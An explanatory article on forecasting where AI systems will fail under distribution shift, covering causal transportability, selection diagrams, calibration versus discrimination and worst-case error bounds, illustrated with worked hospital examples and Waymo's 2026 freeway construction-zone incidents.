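# Forecasting where an AI system will fail: causal transportability, external validation, abstention and deferral

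## What does it mean to forecast where an AI system will fail?

Forecasting where an AI system will fail means trying to predict, before people use it in a new setting, how often it will go wrong there and in what ways. The *source setting* is where developers built and tested the system, and the *target setting* is where people are going to use it. Developers usually split one dataset in two, build the system on one part and test it on the other, so that, as *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) points out, the test data follow the same distribution as the training data by default. A good test score is therefore little evidence of how well the system will work in a hospital, city or year outside the dataset. Researchers in causal inference, medical statistics and machine learning have all developed methods for this problem, which differ mainly in what they require someone to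 know about the target setting.

### A good average and a closed lane

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On November 5, 2026, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, also citing an incident in San Francisco in which a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

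The crash figure and the ban are compatible. An average over miles weights each kind of road by how often the cars drive on it. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 leads past a freeway closure. A car that drove into every closure would then fail on 0.001% of its miles, too few to notice in an overall rate. The closed-lane events also add nothing to the crash figure, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

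An average can also hide differences between cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used data from 2021 to 2024 to compare Waymo's and human drivers' rates of crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small and the whole comparison rests on 64 driverless crashes, so the ranking of cities is uncertain. Even so, applying the 68% figure to a new city would be a guess. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles come from a somewhat different system than the one now on the road.

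### Risk, and the ways a setting can change

The quantity to forecast is the system's *risk*, its average loss in a given setting. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, write the risk in the target setting as

E_T[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the true outcome, f for the system and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows with the badness of the error. The E_T means an average over cases as they arise in the target. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate. Somebody has to choose ℓ, and the choice settles what counts as failure: a loss that counts only crashes scores a car cruising through a construction zone as perfect.

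Risk differs between settings because of *distribution shift*, which is any difference in how the source and target data arise. It comes in several kinds.

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change in frequency, while the outcome depends on them as before. A new hospital has older patients, but a 70-year-old with given symptoms fares the same in either building.
- **Label shift**: the outcome changes in frequency, while the inputs depend on it as before. Flu is commoner in January than in June, and it produces the same fever in both months.
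- **A changed relation between inputs and outcome**, also called conditional shift: a new drug comes into use, and a blood value that used to signal danger no longer does.

Covariate shift alone can substantially raise a model's error rate. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older patients, at both a source hospital and a target hospital. At the source hospital, where 80% of patients are under 65, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. At the target hospital, where only 30% are under 65, the rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%.

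### Discrimination and calibration

An error rate is a crude measure for models that output probabilities, as most medical models do. Such a model can have poor discrimination, poor calibration, or both. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks people who fall ill above those who don't. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, with a tie counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. For example, about 40% of the patients given a 40% risk should fall ill.

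In this example, a model that gives only two scores, 10% and 40%, moves from its source hospital to two invented targets with 200 patients each.

| Setting | Scored 10% | Of these, fell ill | Scored 40% | Of these, fell ill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.70 |
| Target with label shift | 112 | 4 (3.6%) | 88 | 16 (18%) | 0.70 |
| Target with covariate shift | 20 | 2 (10%) | 180 | 72 (40%) | 0.56 |

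At the source, 50 patients fell ill and 150 did not, which makes 7,500 pairs of one ill and one well patient. The ill patient has the higher score in 3,600 pairs and the same score in 3,300. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70.

In the target with label shift, 10% of patients have the disease, compared with 25% at the source. Ill patients still get the high score 80% of the time and well patients 40% of the time, so the model ranks patients as well as it did at the source. But its probabilities are now far too high. Among 200 patients, it predicts about 46 cases and 20 occur. A doctor who treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30% would treat 88 people, 72 of them needlessly.

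The target with covariate shift has the reverse problem. Every probability is correct, so calibration is perfect, but discrimination collapses because nearly all the patients belong to the high-risk group and the model cannot separate them by risk. Calibration holds here because the model's probability was already correct for each kind of patient. If the 10% was an average over two kinds of patient with different risks, a new mix of the two would spoil calibration as well. A forecast that a model "will get worse" at a new hospital doesn't tell the hospital which problem to expect, and the remedies differ. Recalibrating the probabilities is fairly easy once someone has counted the cases, while poor ranking usually calls for new inputs or a new model.

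### Mechanisms and causal diagrams

The kinds of shift describe what changed in the statistics but not why. To predict a shift before seeing it, a person has to reason about causes.

The running example in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* is a diagnostic tool to be used in hospitals that may not be in its training data. The expected difference between hospitals is the doctors' policy on prescribing aspirin, written P(A | K), the probability of aspirin given another variable, K. For illustration, suppose that K is smoking, that half of all patients smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the disease. Doctors at the source hospital give aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and the records include aspirin use but not smoking.

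In those records, 8.4% of the patients on aspirin have the disease, against 3.6% of the rest. A model will learn to treat aspirin as a warning sign, which is useful at the source hospital. At a hospital where doctors give aspirin to half of their patients regardless of smoking, the disease rate is 6% with or without aspirin, so aspirin no longer helps predict the disease. The relation between input and outcome has changed only because doctors prescribe aspirin differently, while the patients' biology is the same.

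A *causal diagram* is a drawing of such a situation, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Here, one arrow runs from smoking to the disease and another to aspirin. A *mechanism* is the process that sets one variable's value from its direct causes and chance. The 80-and-20 rule is the mechanism for aspirin, and the 10-and-2 rule is the one for the disease.

The causal diagram is useful for forecasting because mechanisms can change one at a time. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) states the principle that a variable's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same as long as its own mechanism does not change, however much the other variables shift. A model that predicted the disease from smoking would therefore still work at the second hospital, but the model that relies on aspirin will not. An analyst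 could work that out from the diagram and a suspicion that prescribing habits differ, without any records from the second hospital. A selection diagram is a causal diagram that marks the mechanisms suspected of differing. The forecast depends on someone drawing the arrows correctly and thinking of aspirin.

### When a warning can come

Researchers classify methods for handling shift by what data they need from the target setting. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) distinguishes reactive methods, which typically need representative unlabelled samples from the target, from proactive ones. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020) describes proactive methods as requiring no data from the target population. Both papers are about training models that withstand shift, but the same division applies to warnings of failure. Warnings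 also have a third category, those given case by case after deployment.

**Before any data from the target exist**, the forecaster has the source data, perhaps data from other places, and knowledge of how the settings differ. Causal transportability theory lets the forecaster work out which quantities in the target follow from the available data and a selection diagram. External validation, the medical practice of testing a finished model on people from another place or time, also helps, because a model's record at five other hospitals is some evidence of how it will perform at a sixth. Once the model is tested against outcomes at the sixth hospital, the result is a measurement rather than a forecast. Warnings at this stage are the most useful, because a hospital can still decline to buy the model, but they also depend the most on assumptions.

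**Once unlabelled inputs from the target exist**, a hospital knows who its patients are but not yet which of them the model would misjudge. Label-free performance estimation uses these inputs to estimate how often the model will be wrong. The 12% in the earlier example is such an estimate, combining the source's error rates for younger and older patients with the target's age mix. Ulichney and Coston do the same for models with many inputs, and they also correct for source outcomes that exist only where a doctor ordered a test. Their method assumes that the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both settings, which they acknowledge is not directly testable from the observable data. When they deliberately violated this assumption in simulations, every estimator they tried, including their own, became more biased as the violation grew. In the aspirin example, the age mix, the sex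 ratio and even the share of patients on aspirin could be identical in both hospitals, and an estimate from inputs alone would show no problem.

For a single case, the forecast concerns one patient or one stretch of road rather than a whole setting. Selective prediction lets the system decline the case, and learning to defer trains a rule for sending it to a person. Waymo has a version of this arrangement, in which remote staff can step in when a car meets a problem. But a car has no basis for requesting help if it takes a closed lane for an open one. In June, Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that one cause of its cars' failures was not recognising the construction zone (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

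### What counts as a successful forecast

A useful forecast of where an AI system will fail must specify the setting and the kind of failure, be made before the outcomes are known, and be possible to prove wrong. "At this hospital the model will predict about twice as many cases as occur, and its AUC will stay within 0.03 of the source value" meets these requirements. "The model may perform poorly on unfamiliar data" is too vague, since it is true of every model. A forecast that nothing will fail also qualifies. Because a forecaster who predicts failure everywhere never misses one, a fair test needs many forecasts of no failure.

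Forecasts of success are also useful in practice. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a system should work. It defines the envelope as the largest part of the range of use where expected validity stays above a chosen level and can be predicted accurately enough. On this view, an unreliable system can still be useful if people know where it is reliable.

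Naming the setting is hard. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) want regulators to require explicit boundaries that cover tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries. They doubt that a benchmark average can serve as a guarantee for open-ended conversation with a language model unless someone can justify the assumptions that link the test to future use, because what a user types next depends partly on the model's last reply.

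By this standard, the November freeway failures were forecastable, at least in an easy sense. The June filing lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, and seven more on May 18 in which cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In late July, as the freeway service was gradually returning, someone could have predicted that the cars would do this again. That prediction would have specified the place and the failure, could have been wrong, and would have been right by November 5. But it would only have extended a pattern already seen in the target setting. A more impressive forecast would have come before Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and would have singled out closures from the other things that can go wrong at speed.

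A software fix also implies a forecast that the failure will stop. California's regulator found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the corrective actions that followed the May events. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes at the time of its two November recalls. Those recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal describes a similar sequence with stopped school buses, where most of the violations under federal investigation came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

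Unlike those forecasts, many published estimates are never checked against actual outcomes. Ulichney and Coston trained a model on records from one American intensive-care hospital and estimated its risk at three others with different mixes of patients. When they simulated the outcomes, they could compare each estimate with the truth, and theirs was the least biased at those three hospitals. They could not make this comparison for the real laboratory results, because patients whose doctors had not ordered a test had no result.

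## What can a selection diagram tell us about a new setting?

A selection diagram can show which findings from one setting carry over to another, and what someone would have to measure in the new setting to adjust the rest. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, devised it with clinical trials in mind. For example, a trial in one city finds that a treatment works, and doctors in another city want to know how well it would work there. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), Pearl and Bareinboim describe earlier writing on this problem as mainly about "threats", or what can go wrong when people apply a result elsewhere. They wanted to find assumptions that, if true, would justify applying it. They discuss prediction only briefly, near the end of the paper, but much the same tools work for it.

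### Arrows and selection nodes

Behind every causal diagram stands a *structural causal model*. It has four parts, as Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it: the variables under study, background factors outside the model, a function for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and its background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. In the aspirin example, with K for smoking, A for aspirin and Y for the disease, the functions are

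K = f_K(u_K),  A = f_A(K, u_A),  Y = f_Y(K, u_Y)

where each u stands for chance and everything else outside the model. The analyst doesn't need to know any of these functions. The diagram records only which variables go into each one, and the missing arrows do most of the work. By drawing no arrow from aspirin to the disease, the analyst claims that giving people aspirin would not change their chance of having it.

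Giving people aspirin is different from observing that they take it. Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x for everyone. The intervention replaces X's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. At the source hospital, P(disease | aspirin) is 8.4%, but P(disease | do(aspirin)) is 6%, the rate among all patients, because giving people aspirin doesn't change whether they smoke. A randomised trial measures P(disease | do(aspirin)).

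A selection diagram adds square nodes, labelled S, to this picture. The analyst draws an arrow from a selection node to a variable whenever that variable's function, or the distribution of its background factors, might differ between the two settings. This includes population differences, so if one city's residents are older than another's, a node points to age. A node means only that the mechanisms might differ, so the diagram is still correct if they turn out to be the same. Leaving a node out is a stronger claim, that the two settings share the mechanism. An analyst who puts a node on every variable can transfer nothing, because the diagram then assumes no shared mechanisms. In the aspirin example, the only node points to aspirin. The lack of a node pointing to the disease is the claim that smokers fall ill at the same rate in both hospitals.

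### Which differences reach the outcome

A difference in one mechanism may not matter for a given prediction. Analysts can check this with *d-separation*, a rule for reading from a diagram which variables carry information about which others. Information can travel along a path of arrows, in either direction, until the analyst blocks it by conditioning on a variable on that path. Conditioning means comparing only cases with the same value of that variable. For example, if two hospitals differ only in their age mix, the difference is irrelevant among patients of the same age.

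The rule reverses at a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. A collider blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it, or on anything it influences, opens the path. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins. Once we know that at least one came up tails, heads on one coin means the other is tails.

Aspirin is a collider on the path S → aspirin ← smoking → disease, so the path stays blocked unless a model uses aspirin. Using aspirin opens the path, which is why a model that does so fails where doctors prescribe differently. The hospital's prescribing policy doesn't affect a model that ignores aspirin.

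In a study of a treatment, the analyst first erases all arrows into the treatment from the diagram, to represent a trial in which only the experimenter decides who gets treated. A set of variables Z is *s-admissible* if, in this altered diagram, conditioning on Z and the treatment blocks every path from the selection nodes to the outcome. The treatment then has the same effect in both settings among people with the same values of Z.

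### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with three examples. In each, a treatment has been tested in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and we want to predict its effect in New York, where there are only ordinary records and no trial. As an invented illustration, suppose the treatment cures 60% of people under 65 and 30% of people 65 or over, and that 20% of Angelenos are in the older group.

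**Age.** New York's population is older, and that is the only difference. A selection node points to age, and age is s-admissible. With an asterisk marking New York, the cure rate there is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

We can drop the asterisk from the first factor because age is s-admissible, and the do(x) from the second because treating people doesn't change their age. The right-hand side is the *transport formula*, which combines the effect in each age group from the trial with the age mix from New York's records. If 40% of New Yorkers are older, the cure rate there is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%, compared with 54% in Los Angeles. Demographers have made this adjustment, called standardisation, for a century, and the diagram adds a way to test when it is right.

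**A proxy for age.** Suppose nobody recorded age, and the trial recorded people's language skills instead. These skills are correlated with age but don't affect the treatment or the cure. Say half of Angelenos under 65 and all those 65 or older have strong skills. The trial shows a cure rate of 50% among people with strong skills, a third of whom are 65 or older, and 60% among the rest. In New York, 80% of people have strong skills, compared with 60% in Los Angeles. Reweighting by skill as if it were age gives an estimated cure rate for New York of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%.

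That answer is wrong whichever way the difference arose. If the two cities have the same age mix and New Yorkers acquire their skills younger, the selection node points to skills, and the Los Angeles figure of 54% applies unchanged. If skills depend on age in the same way in both cities, then New York must be much older, with 60% of its people over 65, and the true cure rate is 42%. New York's skill figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to know from another source why they differ from those in Los Angeles. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

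**A variable that the treatment affects.** Now let Z be a biological marker between treatment and outcome, such as cholesterol. Suppose that the treatment works for 90% of patients whose cholesterol falls and 70% of the others, and that cholesterol falls in 70% of treated Angelenos but only 40% of treated New Yorkers. The selection node points to the marker, and the right formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

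which gives 84% in Los Angeles and 78% in New York. The weights have to come from New Yorkers who take the treatment. Cholesterol levels in the city as a whole would be the wrong weights, because they include untreated people. The formula also requires that no hidden factor influence both who takes the treatment and how their cholesterol responds.

### When no formula exists

Real diagrams can have dozens of variables and many hidden common causes, and the procedure in the 2011 paper misses some effects that carry over. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, fixed this with an algorithm called sID. It splits the question into parts, tries to answer each from either the source experiment or the target's records, and then returns a formula or reports failure. They proved that the algorithm is *complete*, meaning that if it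 fails, no formula exists, however much data the analyst collects.

A quantity is transportable only if every model that fits the diagram and the data gives it the same value. Proving that a quantity is not transportable therefore requires two models that fit the diagram and produce the same data but give the quantity different values. The smallest case has a treatment X, an outcome Y, a hidden factor U that influences both, and a selection node pointing to Y. U is a fair coin flip, and people take the treatment exactly when U is 1. In the source, both models set Y to 1 when X and U differ. In the target, one model sets Y to 1 when X and U are equal, and the other always sets Y to 1.

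Without intervention, people in the target have X equal to U, so the records show Y = 1 for everyone under either model. But if everyone received the treatment, Y would be 1 for half of them under one model and for all of them under the other. No trial at the source or amount of target records can distinguish the two models.

The completeness result is strong but narrow. The algorithm takes the diagram as given and assumes nothing about the shape of the functions, so an analyst who also assumes, say, that effects add up can sometimes transfer more. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* that the theory also handles one quantity at a time and gives only a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the analyst needs other methods, which compute bounds. Even if the answer is yes, computing a number from the formula requires data from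 the target setting.

### From treatment effects to error rates

The expression for an AI system's risk contains no do-operator because nobody intervenes on anything. Cases arrive, the model processes the inputs, and its output is right or wrong. In principle, a hospital could measure the risk directly by collecting correct answers for its own patients. The purpose of transporting the risk from another setting is to avoid that work, or to have an estimate before the model goes into use.

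Pearl and Bareinboim call a statistical relation observationally transportable if an analyst can work it out for the target from full source data plus measurements of only some variables in the target. In one of their examples, the analyst wants a classifier for the target but measures neither its input nor its label there. The analyst can still compute the classifier because only the relation between two other variables has changed, so it is enough to relearn that relation and combine it with the rest of the source model. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) later gave a complete procedure for problems of this kind.

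Even a purely statistical task can need a causal diagram, because a change in one mechanism affects everything downstream, so comparing the source and target distributions doesn't reveal where the change began. Two settings can even have identical distributions but different mechanisms.

According to Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, the diagram guarantees that P(y | z), the distribution used to predict Y from inputs z, is the same in both settings if and only if conditioning on z blocks every path from the selection nodes to Y.

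The same reasoning works for errors. Add a node to the diagram for "the model is wrong", with arrows into it from the outcome and from each of the model's inputs. No selection node points to it directly, because the software and the scoring are the same in both places. If conditioning on Z separates it from the selection nodes, then

R* = Σ_z P(error | z) P*(z)

where R* is the error rate in the target. This is the transport formula again, with errors in place of cures.

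Suppose a model errs on 4% of patients under 65 and 20% of older ones. At the source hospital, a quarter of patients are older, so its error rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. At the new hospital, three quarters are older, so the rate is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 20% = 16%. A forecaster who doesn't yet know the new hospital's age mix can still work out that each extra ten percentage points of older patients adds 1.6 points of error, and that a change in age mix alone can't push the rate above 20%.

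The age calculation works only if no selection node points to anything that determines error within an age group. Suppose the model does worse on smokers, and older patients smoke more at the new hospital. A selection node then points to smoking, and the forecaster needs error rates for each combination of age group and smoking status. If a node points to the disease, perhaps because a new strain is spreading, regrouping patients by their inputs won't help. If the true error rate among older patients at the new hospital were 30%, the overall rate would be 23.5%, but the age calculation would still give 16%.

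*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) shows that, under suitable conditions, source data and the target's inputs are enough to estimate many common measures of a model's performance in the target population. This doesn't require the strong assumption that the model is correctly specified, so the estimates can be valid even for a bad model.

### Features that will mislead

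The diagram also helps to find inputs that will cause trouble, namely those that open a path from a selection node to the outcome. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a small artificial example to show how much such an input can raise a model's error rate. The outcome Y depends on ten observed causes and one hidden factor. A feature W is a near-perfect copy of the hidden factor in both source settings, but matches it only at chance level in the target. Another feature, Z, equals Y nine times in ten and W otherwise. The paper compares the error rates of three models.

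| Model's inputs | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The model that uses W performs very well in both source settings, so testing it in a second setting would not have revealed the problem. The problem is visible in the diagram before any target data exist, because a selection node and the hidden factor, which also influences Y, both point to W. This makes W a collider, like aspirin.

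The bottom two rows show that simple rules can mislead. Relying only on the causes of the outcome, as is often advised, gives a steady but poor error rate of 20% here. The model that uses Z does far better, even though Z is an effect of the outcome. Strictly speaking, Z also fails the separation test, because W influences it. But a model that just repeats Z can be wrong only in the one case in ten where Z follows W, so its error rate can never exceed 10%, whatever happens to W. A selection node marks a mechanism that may change, but it doesn't show how much the change can increase the error. Partial transportability is used to work that out.

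### Removing the mechanism and keeping the feature

An engineer who finds that aspirin will mislead a model could drop aspirin from the inputs. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria call this pruning, and their running example in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* shows that it can remove every input. The full example has another input, chest pain, which the disease causes and aspirin relieves. Because aspirin influences chest pain, conditioning on chest pain also opens the collider. That leaves no safe inputs, so the pruned model gives every patient the average risk of 6%.

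Their alternative, the *surgery estimator*, keeps both inputs and removes the prescribing policy. It predicts as if someone had intervened to set each patient's aspirin use to the value it actually has, which erases every arrow into aspirin. With C for chest pain,

P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) P(C | Y, A)

where ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results for "ill" and "well" to add up to 1. The source data supply both factors on the right, and neither depends on who gets aspirin.

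Suppose that 80% of ill patients have chest pain without aspirin and 50% with it, while the figures for well patients are 20% and 5%. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the formula gives 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 for ill and 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.047 for well, so the estimated risk is 0.03 / 0.077, or 39%. Without aspirin it is 20%. The true risks depend on the hospital's policy:

| Who gets aspirin | True risk with chest pain and aspirin | True risk with chest pain, no aspirin |
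|---|---|---|
| 80% of smokers, 20% of others (the source) | 48% | 13% |
| Half of each group | 39% | 20% |
| 20% of smokers, 80% of others | 27% | 27% |

An ordinary model predicts the source hospital's 48% and 13% at every hospital, while the surgery estimator predicts 39% and 20%. The surgery estimator is wrong at both hospitals. It is closer than the ordinary model at the hospital with the reversed policy, but the ordinary model is right at the source hospital. "Stable" therefore means only that the prediction rule doesn't depend on the prescribing policy, and its probabilities can still be wrong at a given hospital.

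Hidden variables sometimes make the do quantity impossible to compute from source data. The algorithm therefore tries every subset of the remaining inputs, discards those for which it cannot compute the quantity, and picks the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and his co-authors proved that any estimator it returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable surgery estimator exists. The algorithm succeeds wherever pruning does and in some cases where pruning cannot, including those where the outcome's mechanism varies. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* arranges stable methods in a hierarchy whose higher levels disable the unstable arrows more precisely.

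The surgery estimator is stable, but in experiments it was sometimes less accurate than ordinary regression. In simulations of the aspirin example, ordinary regression did better as long as the new prescribing policy was close to the ones in training. Further away, its error grew quickly, while surgery's did not. The other experiment used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, and the task was to predict rentals from the weather in a held-out season. The researchers had to guess the diagram. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. It beat ordinary regression in four tests and lost in four, and its largest loss (a mean squared error of 54.8 against 47.7) was in the season where ordinary regression had its own highest error. Anchor regression, which assumes that shifts stay within a certain size, won or tied for first in the other five tests. The argument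 for surgery depends on large changes of mechanism, and the changes between seasons may have been too small to show its advantage.

### What the user has to supply

All of these calculations require a causal diagram, and a small mistake in it can reverse the answer. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example in which a single arrow determines whether a result is transportable. Algorithms that infer causal structure from data can help draw the diagram, and *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding s-admissible sets without one. But data can't always determine which diagram is correct, as the language-skills example shows.

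The analyst must also list the mechanisms that may change. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because the analyst has to compare two places rather than describe one. Anyone who omits a selection node is claiming that the mechanism is the same in both places, so a cautious analyst will include many nodes and then have many variables to adjust for, as Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variable selection for transportability*.

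Mehrotra and colleagues simulated a treatment whose effect was 70 in the source population and 40 in the target. Every set of variables that included the necessary one gave unbiased estimates. Adding other causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, while adding variables that merely differed between the populations made them less precise. The researchers advise analysts to start with the causes of the outcome rather than the most visible differences between the populations.

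Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe a way to avoid writing the list by hand, but it relies on the strong assumption that any mechanism shared by all the source settings also holds in the target. If five source hospitals followed the same prescribing guideline, their data would not show that aspirin is a risky input. The problem would appear only when the model made errors at a sixth hospital with a different guideline.

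The two settings must also overlap. Every kind of patient in the target, as defined by the variables in Z, needs some chance of appearing in the source. Mehrotra and colleagues call this condition transport-positivity. If the source hospital had treated nobody over 65, there would be no 20% error rate to reweight. An analyst could extend a trend from younger patients. Such extrapolation caused no bias in Mehrotra and colleagues' simulations, but they had given their estimator the correct form of equation.

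Thin overlap also makes the forecast imprecise. If the 20% came from 5 errors among 25 older patients, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 41%. Even if the 4% for younger patients were exact, the forecast for the new hospital would then range from 6% to 32%.

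## What can be said when the diagram does not settle the answer?

Even when a selection diagram doesn't determine a model's error rate in the target setting, it can limit how high the rate could be. The previous section had a small example: a model that repeats the feature Z can be wrong in at most 10% of cases, whatever happens to W. Jalaldoust and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, which they call *partial transportability*. For a given classifier h, the goal is to find a number q_max such that

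R*(h) ≤ q_max

in every target setting compatible with the source data and the diagram. The bound is *tight* if some compatible target reaches it (or comes as close as we like), so that nobody could lower it without new data or assumptions. As with any quantity that isn't transportable, collecting more source records doesn't help.

### A drug, a hidden cause and three hospitals

The smallest example in the paper has an input X and an outcome Y, each 0 or 1, and a hidden factor that influences both. For instance, X could be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and the hidden factor how ill the patient is.

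There are two source hospitals. Patients in the target respond to the drug as patients do at Hospital 1, and doctors in the target prescribe it as doctors do at Hospital 2. The classifier predicts that patients on the drug will not recover and that everyone else will. It is wrong for about one patient in ten at Hospital 1 and one in twenty at Hospital 2, and no other rule does better at either.

To find the highest possible error rate in the target, we need to describe every causal model that fits the diagram. The hidden factor could take any number of values, but a patient can respond to the drug in only four ways: recover with or without it, recover in neither case, recover only with it, or recover only without it. Each patient also either takes the drug or doesn't, which makes eight groups. A *canonical model* lists the share of patients in each group. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced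 the idea in the 1990s for trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they are assigned. Researchers later proved that canonical models can reproduce everything that any causal model with the same diagram can, as long as the observed variables have finitely many values.

Each hospital gets its own canonical model, and the problem is then to

maximise P*(Y = X)

subject to

P*(response type) = P¹(response type),  P*(takes the drug) = P²(takes the drug),

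and to the condition that the models for Hospitals 1 and 2 reproduce those hospitals' records. The classifier is wrong exactly when Y equals X, so the first line is its error rate. The two equalities express the shared mechanisms. Everything here is a sum of shares, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve exactly.

At Hospital 1, 77% of patients take the drug. The records don't show anyone's response type. For instance, a patient who took the drug and didn't recover might or might not have recovered without it. The programme can use whichever split produces the most errors in the target. The table gives one solution, as percentages of all patients at each hospital.

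| Response type | Hospital 1, on the drug | Hospital 1, not on it | Target, on the drug | Target, not on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 72.25 | 0 | 0 | 72.25 |
| Always recovers | 0 | 18.25 | 14 | 4.25 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Recovers only without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both hospitals have the same mix of response types, and 14% of the target's patients take the drug, the same share as at Hospital 2. But Hospital 1 gives the drug mainly to patients who won't recover, while the target gives it only to patients who would recover anyway. The classifier is wrong for 95.75% of the target's patients.

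Jalaldoust and colleagues report a far lower worst case for this classifier, 18%. That is close to the answer for a diagram without the hidden factor, where Hospital 1's error rates (6% among patients on the drug and 21% among the rest) would also apply in the target, giving 0.14 × 6% + 0.86 × 21%, or about 19%. But the diagram in the example includes the hidden factor, and the maximum of the programme printed in the paper is 96%. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, including this one hidden common cause raises the worst case from about 19% to 96%.

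### From canonical models to neural networks

A canonical model needs a separate response type for every possible function from a variable's causes to its value. If the variable and its causes are all yes-or-no, there are 4 such functions with one cause, 256 with three, and more than 4 billion with five. The outcome in the previous section's artificial example has ten causes, so it would need far more response types.

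*Neural-TR*, the paper's algorithm for larger problems, uses neural networks instead of lists of types. In each setting, every variable has a network that computes its value from its direct causes and some random numbers. Variables with a hidden common cause share a random number. If no selection node points to a variable, its source and target networks share parameters, which replaces the equality constraints. The algorithm trains the source networks to reproduce the source data and adjusts the target's free networks to maximize the classifier's error. To save computation, it first learns any part of the problem that transports outright and then keeps that part fixed.

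The artificial example shows how far a source score can be from the worst case. The last column below follows from the example's equations.

| Model's inputs | Source 1 | One possible target | Worst target Neural-TR found | Worst possible target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 49% | about 90% | almost 100% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 4% | 5% | almost 10% |

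The model that uses W does worst where W, which used to match the hidden factor, is nearly always its opposite. The model that uses Z, an effect of the outcome, has the lowest worst-case error of the three. A simulation of Alzheimer's disease prediction showed the same pattern. When the mechanism for blood pressure changed, the two models that used blood pressure fell to chance level in the worst case, while a model that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

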